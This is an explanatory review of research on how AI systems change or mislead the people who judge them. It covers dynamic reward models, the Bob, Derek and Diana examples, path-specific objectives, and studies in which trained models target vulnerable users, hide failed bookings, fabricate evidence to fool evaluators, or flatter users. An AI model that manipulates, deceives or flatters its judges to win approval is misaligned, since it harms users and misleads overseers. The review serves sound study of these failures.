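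In the simulation, averaged over 150 users, a system with information about both preferences and irrationalities got people to finish about 77% of its videos and left them with a reward of about −2.4. When a system always chose the video the user would most prefer, people finished only 46% of the videos but received a reward of about +3. Among the systems designed to get completed views, the one that started with information about only preferences did the least damage, but it became more harmful as it learned the user's irrationalities. The one that started with information about only irrationalities did the most damage at first, and improved as it learned what the user liked.

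Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is better for an AI to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce values from behaviour. Their simulation supports this for the early stages, but it also shows that ignorance is a weak safeguard, because all the systems that aimed at completed views moved towards the same harmful behaviour as they watched the user, including one that began with no information. The difference between −2.4 and +3 came from the systems' goals. The model also builds in that difference, because its tricks don't benefit the user and the recommender's reward doesn't depend on what the user gets out of watching.

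Keeping information about biases from a system also has drawbacks, as the heroin case illustrates. Gorman and Armstrong cite a milder example from a field experiment, in which some users clicked more because they could not find what they were looking for. The researchers called this "negative engagement". A system that treated every click as a sign of interest would make the site harder to use. One that detected the frustration could fix the search, but it could also learn how to prolong the frustration.

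## Whose judgement counts when a person's values change

An AI could aim to satisfy people as they are before it influences them, as they are afterwards, or as they would have been without its influence. The sealed-envelope remedy takes the last option by choosing a default policy. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts and found that each one either encourages influence people may not want or stops the AI from doing much.

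### A model in which the judge can change

A standard mathematical model of an AI acting over time has a world in some state *s*. The AI takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s*′, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic reward model adds the person's evaluating state, written θ, which combines their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action now influences both the world and the person:

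*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

is the probability that the world moves to *s*′ and the person to θ′. Each evaluating state has its own reward function *R*_θ, so one event can have several scores, and the model does not specify which of them counts.

In principle, designers would find *R*_θ by running the best available method for learning rewards on someone in state θ. Current methods also pick up moods, biases and false beliefs, so θ can change without the person's values changing in the ordinary sense. Carroll and colleagues assume that all these reward functions are already known. This makes their negative results stronger, because the difficulties remain even when the AI knows what the person would say in each state.

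Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories until an AI shows him some. Seeing them makes him a believer by the next step, and a step without them returns him to his original state. The original Bob and the believer score the AI's actions as follows.

| What the AI does in one step | Score from the original Bob | Score from the believing Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Shows no conspiracy content | 10 | −100 |
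| Shows conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Bob wants the AI to keep using his scores even after Bob has turned into the other version. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every evaluating state the person could reach. If one policy is best under all of them, the AI can follow it without anyone having to decide whose judgement counts.

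The baseline for measuring influence is an inaction policy, under which the AI always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probability of any path their evaluating state could take, compared with inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so an AI can have an influence incentive even if changing the person is not how it earns its score.

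### Why influencing Bob pays

One plausible objective is to let the person living through each moment judge that moment, and to add up the scores:

*R*_θ₀ + *R*_θ₁ + … ,

where θ₀ is the person's state at the first step, θ₁ their state at the second, and so on. Recommender systems that maximise total clicks or watch time do roughly this, because each click comes from the user as they are when they click.

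The AI adds up its score over *H* steps, a number called its horizon. If it leaves Bob alone throughout, it scores 10*H*. If it shows him conspiracy content throughout, the original Bob scores the first step at −100 and the believing Bob scores each later step at 100, for a total of 100*H* − 200. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but influencing him scores higher over three steps (100 against 30) and over any longer horizon.

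The three-step totals depend heavily on who does the judging.

| Strategy over three steps | Bob judges each step as it happens | Final Bob judges all three | Initial Bob judges all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracy content | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always show it | 100 | 300 | −300 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that, even if the numbers are right, they show that Bob is better off as a believer only under two disputed assumptions: that well-being over time is a sum of momentary scores, and that scores from different selves are on a common scale. Letting the original Bob give a score much worse than −100, to reflect how strongly he objects, would not solve the problem. If he may raise his penalty to block the influence, the believing Bob may raise his reward to restore it, and the two could keep changing their scores indefinitely.

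### Long horizons

Bob's case illustrates a general result. Carroll and colleagues prove it for situations with finitely many states, predictable transitions and just two evaluating states, where the person starts in one and can never return to it after moving to the other. Suppose that some policy earns a higher average score per step after the change than any policy can earn without it. Then, for a long enough horizon, adding up momentary scores creates an influence incentive. In symbols, the condition is

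*r*(influenced) − max *r*(not influenced) > ε, for some positive ε,

where *r* is the long-run average score per step, judged each time by the person as they then are.

The reason is that a one-off loss matters less as the horizon grows. If influence loses *C* points once and gains *g* points at every step, it raises the total over a horizon of *H* steps whenever *gH* is greater than *C*. In Bob's case *C* is 200 and *g* is 90, so any horizon above 2.2 steps is enough. (The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, who can return to his original state, but the arithmetic is the same.) A finite penalty for a prior objection can therefore delay the influence but can't prevent it. Changing the original Bob's −100 to −10,000 would protect him only up to a horizon of about 112 steps.

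### Short horizons

Shortening an AI's planning horizon can prevent some forms of influence, but it can encourage others that work immediately. An AI that plans only five steps ahead cannot discover a form of influence that takes ten, and influence that greatly lowers its score at first may not make up the loss in time. But in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender system can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns a higher score immediately, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later scores. A system that considers only the next step always shows clickbait to a user who is not yet disillusioned. A longer horizon accounts for the later losses, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

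Even then, what the system shows depends on how it plans. If it adds up scores over a fixed number of steps, it shows news until the last step and then switches to clickbait, because the disillusionment would come after the scoring ends. If it looks two or more steps ahead and makes a new plan after every step, it never reaches a last step, so it keeps showing news.

A longer horizon can also make another kind of influence worthwhile. It might remove the incentive for clickbait but allow the system to discover how to get users addicted. There also isn't always a single horizon length beyond which influence is worthwhile. In an example from the paper's appendix, an AI earns 1 point a step if it leaves a person alone. If it influences them, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that.

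| Horizon (steps) | Total if the AI leaves the person alone | Total if it influences them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

The system benefits from influencing the person only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested it at 5 steps and at 16 would find nothing wrong. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is beneficial at every odd horizon and no even one, though they don't expect real systems to behave like that.

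### Serving the person as they were

If the problem is that the AI can choose its future judges, designers could have the person's initial self judge everything. The AI would then gain nothing from a more favourable judge later. This protects the original Bob, but if Bob already believes the theories when the designers record his preferences, the AI keeps him a believer. If he came to doubt them by chance, the AI would draw him back in. Recording his preferences again at intervals might not help, since the believing Bob would ask for more of the same each time.

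The initial self can also ask for something that makes the later self miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it until his AI assistant motivates him. Once he is a poet, he hates it, and rates each step of that life at −10. An AI that serves the initial Derek encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one for as long as it can.

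In doing so, the AI also changes Derek's preferences, although its objective does not reward the change. Living the life that the ambitious Derek wants turns him into someone who does not want it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the AI would behave the same way however miserable the later Derek became, because its objective gives no weight to the later Derek's preferences.

Parfit's example does not show that the AI must be wrong to help Derek, because some people would choose an unhappy life of poetry and stand by the choice. But the Derek in the example does not stand by it, and the AI would still help him pursue it.

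### Eight objectives compared

The table lists the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared. The results are for Bob starting in his original state, except where they refer to a believing Bob.

| Objective | Rationale | Result for Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time: the person judges each step as they are at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Turns him into a believer if the horizon is three steps or more | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
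| Final: the person at the end judges every step | People refine their judgements over time | Turns him into a believer, even with a horizon of one step | Gives no weight to earlier objections |
| Initial: the person at the start judges every step | If changes in the person do not count, the AI has no reason to cause them | Leaves him alone, but keeps a believing Bob as he is | Blocks later changes of mind, and can make the later self miserable |
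| Natural shifts: the judge at each step is the person as they would have been by then under inaction | People develop without AI, and this development should count | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people develop further, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained: real-time scores, but the AI may not change how the person's evaluating state develops | Without influence, real-time scores are safe to use | Leaves him alone | Rules out beneficial influence, and often leaves little but inaction |
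| Myopic: the AI considers only the current step | An AI that ignores the future has no reason to shape it | Leaves him alone, but feeds a believing Bob more content | Allows clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged: one chosen reward function judges every step | Some judgements are better than others | Depends on which Bob the designers choose | Requires a moral choice, and can still move the person away from the chosen judgement |
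| Unanimous improvement: every version of the person must rate the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction | No version of the person should lose out | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Several of these objectives resemble existing practice. Developers usually train chatbots on comparisons that people make after reading the answers, which is close to using a final judge who has been exposed to the answer. This training is also myopic if it scores each reply separately. If developers first learned a reward model and then trained the system to maximise it over long conversations, the objective would be closer to serving the initial self. Extrapolated values could serve as the privileged judgement.

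In the poet example, an AI pursuing the final objective encourages Derek to write until just before the end and then stops. His ambition returns in time for the final judgement, and he approves of all the years he hated while living through them. A final judgement can therefore fail even when the final judge has the same values as the initial one.

Carroll and colleagues propose unanimous improvement themselves. Let *EU*_θ(π) be the expected total score of policy π according to evaluating state θ. The policy qualifies if

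*EU*_θ(π) ≥ *EU*_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ.

The AI must pick a qualifying policy under which no version of the person could be made better off without making another worse off. In Bob's example, showing conspiracy content lowers the original Bob's total by 110 per step compared with inaction, so he can veto it, and only inaction qualifies.

Requiring unanimity can also allow influence that leaves the person less satisfied. In an example that Carroll and colleagues describe as somewhat implausible, a man called Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for. He wants to drink two units, so he drinks one. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. The original Charlie approves because he now drinks the amount he wanted, and the anxious versions of Charlie also prefer two units to one, so the AI makes him anxious. But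 Charlie's own score for his situation falls from −1 to −5. All the versions approve despite this drop because each judges the water by his own standard, and none gets to compare being anxious with being calm.

These examples are tiny, and their numbers were chosen to expose failures. They show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would in a real assistant. They also don't show that designers have to find a perfect objective. Carroll and colleagues observe that people usually manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when someone changes, and they hope AI systems could do the same.

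### The same numbers in another story

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the trainer nudges her, she exercises, feels energetic and then wants nudges, even on future days when she will be tired. She now scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same scores and transitions as Bob.

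Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might welcome its influence on Diana. An objective that depends only on the scores and transitions has to treat the two cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong by these people's standards. Real-time and final judgement favour influence in both cases if the horizon is long enough, while unanimous improvement favours inaction in both.

Diana's case is also open to dispute, because she asked not to be bothered and some people would call it paternalistic for the trainer to override her. The argument requires only that two situations with the same numbers could call for different behaviour.

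A natural reply is that the numbers omit relevant differences between the two cases. Bob probably now believes false things, whereas Diana doesn't, and she might have said last week that she would like a push. The tests of disclosure and selectivity would detect such differences. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description might separate the cases, but doubt that designers could ever collect everything that matters and express it as scores. They also acknowledge that their model lets people like Diana score being nudged but gives them no direct way to express preferences about how they change, such as becoming the kind of person who likes being nudged.

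Adding the evaluating state to the AI's description of the world does not correct a mistaken choice of judge. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have chosen an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a single fixed reward, if necessary by including the whole history in the description. The rewritten problem gives the same behaviour.

### Cutting the path through a person's preferences

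Some designers would rather remove the AI's incentive to change people than decide which changes are good. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for "delicate" state, meaning parts of the world where a reward is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, because designers may not trust themselves to rank such beliefs or may think it wrong for an AI to promote any ranking.

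A system with a path-specific objective compares each action with a default action. It calculates an action's benefits as if the delicate state had developed as it would have after the default action. Suppose a recommender can choose between two videos (the numbers are invented). The first keeps the user watching for 5 minutes and gives them a taste for outrage that leads to 20 more minutes of viewing later. The second keeps them watching for 8 minutes and doesn't change their tastes. An ordinary system counts 25 minutes for the first video and 8 for the second, so it picks the first. A system with a path-specific objective leaves out the 20 minutes, because they depend on the change in taste, and picks the second.

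Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained in this way has no incentive to control the delicate state. They draw the situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward. The method removes the arrows from the action to the delicate state, so no such chain is left. The system also doesn't try to keep people's preferences constant. A system that did could end up resisting changes that people make for themselves.

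The proof does not rule out side effects. If the outrage video kept the user watching for 9 minutes, the system would choose it for the watch time, and the user's taste would still change. Derek's assistant could likewise push him into poetry to satisfy the ambition he would have had without the assistant. The results are safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs might be fairly stable, but say that proving stability is an open challenge. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings are stable, and cite a simulated recommender system from Farquhar and colleagues' own paper as evidence.

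The calculation also requires an effect that no experiment can measure beyond a single step, because nobody can observe a user who has watched the outrage video but has the later tastes of someone who hasn't. Designers therefore need a reliable model of how content changes people, and the proof doesn't cover cases where that model is wrong.

### Limits on how far an AI may move someone

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose to limit how they do it. In their framework, Constructive Alignment, the AI maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to the five limits described earlier. Kanwal and Tran chose all five themselves and present them as one possible set, although their name for the limits, "meta-preferences", suggests that they come from the person's own wishes about how to change.

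Their limit on influence has a simple form. Let Δ*ₜ* be the distance at step *t* between the preferences the person is expected to have with the AI and those they would be expected to have under a comparison policy. The AI must keep

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ*_T* ≤ *B* and Δ*ₜ* ≤ δ at every step,

where *B* limits the total change and δ how far the person's preferences may be from the comparison at any one step. A strict enough δ would protect Bob, whose preferences reverse in a single step. But Diana's reverse by the same amount, so this limit on its own cannot separate the two stories.

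The framework can distinguish conspiracy content from a reminder to exercise because, unlike the dynamic reward model, it represents beliefs and preferences as different variables. The conspiracy content would break the limit on factual errors if the theories were false, but the reminder would not. This distinction helps when the AI would create a misled judge, but it offers less protection against an altered judge. Requiring reflective endorsement does not solve this, because the Bob who believes the theories would endorse what happened to him.

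The framework also distinguishes the AI's decisions from designers' choices about the interaction, such as how a menu frames the options. Either could change users in harmful ways, but retraining the AI would address only the changes caused by its decisions.

Kanwal and Tran criticise unanimous improvement because following it would often mean doing nothing. Their approach allows more, but they do not prove that any useful policy can meet all five limits at once, and they report no experiment. Constructive Alignment proposes what designers should measure and restrict, but it does not yet offer a guarantee like the one for path-specific objectives.

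### Learning from someone who is still learning

People's behaviour can change while their values stay the same. Someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers may have preferred thrillers all along without knowing it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. The person has a fixed reward function and learns about it by choosing and experiencing the result, but the observer sees only the choices. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would treat the early experiments as the choices of someone who already knew what they liked.

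What the observer can learn depends on how the person learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the person's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then find the best option by guessing that the person's latest choice is their favourite. If each choice is worth between 0 and 1, and the person loses at most *f*(*T*) in total over *T* choices, someone who followed the observer's guesses would lose at most 1 + *f*(*T*).

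The observer cannot learn the rest of the person's preferences from this assumption alone. Suppose someone watches a thriller every night. They may love thrillers and hate everything else, or they may like all films equally. No other choice would suit them better in either case, so the observer cannot learn which is true by watching them for more nights. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method of estimating the full reward function has an error that does not shrink with more data.

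The observer can do better if the person makes informative mistakes. In the Boltzmann model, a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β*R*), where *R* is their current estimate of its reward and β measures how reliably they choose the better option. The observer estimates the differences in reward from how often the person picks each option. If someone picks thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30%, and β is 1, the estimated gap in reward is log(60/30), or about 0.69. Early experiments distort these percentages, but their effect fades as the person learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person's total error grows in proportion to √*T*, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the average error per choice tends towards zero.

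This guarantee requires the observer to know β and the person to have tried every option. It also has the odd implication, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues recognise, that the person must eventually know their own rewards exactly and still choose imperfectly. They conjecture, but do not prove, a similar rate for a different measure of error that compares choice probabilities instead of rewards.

This model assumes that the true reward never changes, so it describes Bob only if he already liked conspiracy theories but had not yet discovered this. An observer relying on the model would attribute his early avoidance to inexperience and treat his later appetite as what he had wanted from the start. The model also assumes that the observer only watches, so it does not cover an AI that supplies the conspiracy content and then learns from what Bob chooses next.

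## Whether training on human approval produces manipulation: the experiments

In theory, a system trained on approval gains by deceiving or changing its judges whenever that is easier than serving them. Fully testing whether this happens in practice would require training one model on real people's approval and a similar model on something else, letting people talk to both for months, and measuring what those people believe and value before and afterwards. Each of the main experiments has tested part of this. Unlike in the persuasion experiments described earlier, nobody told these models to change anyone's mind.

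### Models trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. It started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations, and the researchers then trained it to give more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

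| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tempted by drugs, violence or theft talks to it as a therapist | Supporting the temptation | Encourage the user and leave out the harm |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it, because simulated users then had a good experience | Leave out the bad consequences |
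| A user's political question reveals their opinion | Agreeing | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The user with the imaginary booking is a misled judge, who wants a ticket and wrongly believes they have one. A user who gives up the trip is closer to an altered judge. In one attempt to talk a user out of going, the chatbot asked, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The would-be drug user and the political partisan are neither misled nor altered at first, because the chatbot sides with something they already want or believe. It can win their approval without changing them, although they might not endorse its help on reflection.

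Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users exploitable, giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The other users made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes. It gave everyone else appropriate advice, so a developer who looked only at average behaviour would have missed the problem. After training, the chatbot also scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

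The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

These results show what training can do with exploitable ratings, but not how many real people would give such ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that their rule for the undecided users, who enjoy the harmful choice and then rate the chatbot well, is unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model. They also tried training over conversations of up to 10 steps, but the training was too unstable to make the harm noticeably worse. The experiments therefore do not test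 the theoretical prediction that longer horizons encourage influence.

The simulated users also had no values that could outlast a conversation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) had earlier simulated users whose preferences change with what they see. In one version, an ordinary recommender scored 7.49 by users' current preferences but −0.08 by their initial ones. A recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences scored 5.28 by current preferences and 6.21 by initial ones. The ordinary recommender changed the preferences it was judged by, but those changes followed rules that the researchers had programmed.

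### Evaluators who accepted wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), real people judged the answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's judgements, typically through a reward model. In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

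The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions or problems per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

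| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

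The models hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. Evaluators did worse than chance when judging the model trained with the first reward. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a different mix of questions.

The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. These evaluators are misled judges, because they wanted correct answers throughout and were paid to find them. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people much less.

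Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned whether this was ordinary RLHF, after examining the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. Carroll had co-led the study with simulated users, and all three accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead. But they found that during training the model received only a short extract from each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the extracts contained too little information to settle the question. The reward model received none of the passage. Because the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, there was little to learn except how to sound convincing.

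Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but the original result also depended on other details of the set-up.

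The critics tested only one of the three cases and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. In the programming task, the training code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. In a reply that appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that cutting inputs short is common where computing power is limited, and that real judges cannot check a long article in a few minutes either. Their point about judges fairly describes much human feedback, but a developer would normally want the model itself to have read the text it answers questions about. The human results still show that training can produce answers that fool careful people, though how often ordinary RLHF does so is an open question.

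### When the judges choose correctly

Training can also go wrong when nobody has deceived or changed the judges. Developers often ask judges to compare answers written by the model they are training. If the model's better answers also promote a brand, judges will choose them for their quality, and the data will seem to show that people like the brand. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) gives that name to cases where a model's outputs shape the preference data in this way and so reinforce unwanted behaviour. This can happen even when the model has no information that it is being trained.

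A small invented example shows why more data of the same kind does not help. Let *q* be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a poor one, and let *b* be 1 if the answer mentions the brand and 0 if it does not. Suppose that the model's good answers always mention the brand and its poor ones never do. Three reward functions,

*r* = 2*q*, *r* = *q* + *b* and *r* = 2*b*,

all put the better answer ahead by 2 points in every comparison, so the judges' choices fit them equally well. They disagree only about answers that the model has not written. A good answer without the brand would get 2, 1 or 0.

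In their main experiment, Hahm and colleagues used a harmless habit, saying the word "AI". They trained a small model to respond to requests containing "can you" with good answers that used the word about half the time, and poor answers without it the rest of the time. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the chosen answer contained the word and the rejected one did not, while the reverse happened in 0.1%. When people did the ranking, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

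When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79% of the time. But a reward model trained on its rankings scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of such pairs. After further training, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%.

The effect also occurred with brand promotion, sexist claims and chatbot self-preservation. In these cases, the researchers used a reward model to choose the best of up to 16 answers, without training the chatbot further. An independent reward model that penalized the word "AI" did not prevent the effect, because the best available answers contained it. The effect disappeared only when answers with and without the word were about equally good.

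The judges here made sensible choices and were neither misled nor altered, but training on those choices reinforced an unwanted habit that came with the better answers, much as in Dragan's example of persuasion that helps an assistant to teach. However, the researchers deliberately created this link between quality and the habit. When they used the distorted comparisons to train two other models without the link, the word became more common, but only from 10% to 21% of answers in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether alignment tampering arises naturally in standard training.

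### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally did so. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from earlier the same week, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term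 feedback".

OpenAI's release process did not catch the problem. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. That response was a poor check, because training had rewarded the model for being liked. OpenAI began the release on 24 April, decided by 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should, and started restoring the previous version the next day.

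This is evidence from a real product that user ratings can contribute to flattery, as the study with simulated users had predicted. It does not show that GPT-4o learned to pick out vulnerable people. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings alone contributed. OpenAI's account also does not measure how the update affected users' beliefs or values.

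### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured some of these effects on people. They first tested 11 AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a dispute. In every post they used, other readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, but the models told the writer otherwise in 51% of cases on average.

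They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the readers' verdict. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or non-flattering chatbot. Participants answered questions afterwards on scales from 1 to 7.

| Effect of flattery, compared with no flattery | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
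|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. Training on these ratings would reward the answers that left people more certain and less willing to make peace. The experiments did not include that training, but they show why it could make an AI more flattering.

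One possible explanation is that the flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Its one-sided account may have misled users without making them care less about treating others fairly. Some of the difference may also come from the other AI making people doubt themselves, since the experiments compared the two AIs with each other. People answered straight after reading or talking, so the results describe immediate effects on beliefs and intentions. We don't know how many participants later apologised.

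### Signs of harm in real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and outside colleagues looked for such effects in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated each relevant conversation for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that depended on the user's own values. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human rating on a four-level scale.

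Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would still include 76,000 with a severe risk of this kind. Moderate or severe risks of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The researchers looked for signs of actual harm as well as risk. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Most of them still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case where a user's moral judgements had demonstrably departed from their own values.

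The false beliefs usually began as users' own suspicions. Claude enthusiastically confirmed them, and users built on its answers. Users also often asked Claude to judge whether they or someone else had behaved badly, and they rarely disagreed with its answer.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for each of the three kinds of risk. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term ratings may conflict with people's longer-term interests, but add that people may simply like to defer to an adviser. Risks became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have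 changed.

These are correlations without a comparison group. They show that people often approve of conversations that could harm them, but not that training on such approval caused Claude's behaviour.

### Attempts to prevent it

The most obvious remedies have had mixed results. Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the chatbot's training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to stop the chatbot encouraging the exploitable users, though it scored better on standard safety tests. They also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but the booking chatbot switched from lying about successful bookings to steering users away from booking, as the restaurant assistant described earlier does.

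Hahm and colleagues tested three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features of an answer. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's answers over the original model's, with ties counting as half.

| Reward model | Highest share of answers containing "AI" | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Over 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

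The methods that held back the unwanted word also held back the improvement in quality. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model involved a similar trade-off, and the word kept spreading quickly until the fourth round. We would expect this if quality and the word nearly always occur together. It would be more promising to show judges good answers without the word and poor answers with it, since their choices would show whether they are choosing quality or the word.

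Detection is also difficult. Hahm and colleagues looked for requests where a model's answers fell into two distinct groups with different rewards, but their method had a false positive rate of 56%. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from their model's internal activity, but did no better than chance. A similar technique had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

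OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Asking people later how satisfied they are could reveal some regret that immediate ratings miss. These promises are not evidence that the changes work.

### Whether anyone's values changed

The evidence is much better for misled judges than for altered ones, and the clearest examples of altered judges come from simulations.

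| Setting | Study | Misled judges | Altered judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Williams and colleagues | Users who believed in false bookings | Users steered away from a trip |
| Simulation | *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* | Not the subject | Users whose preferences shifted as programmed |
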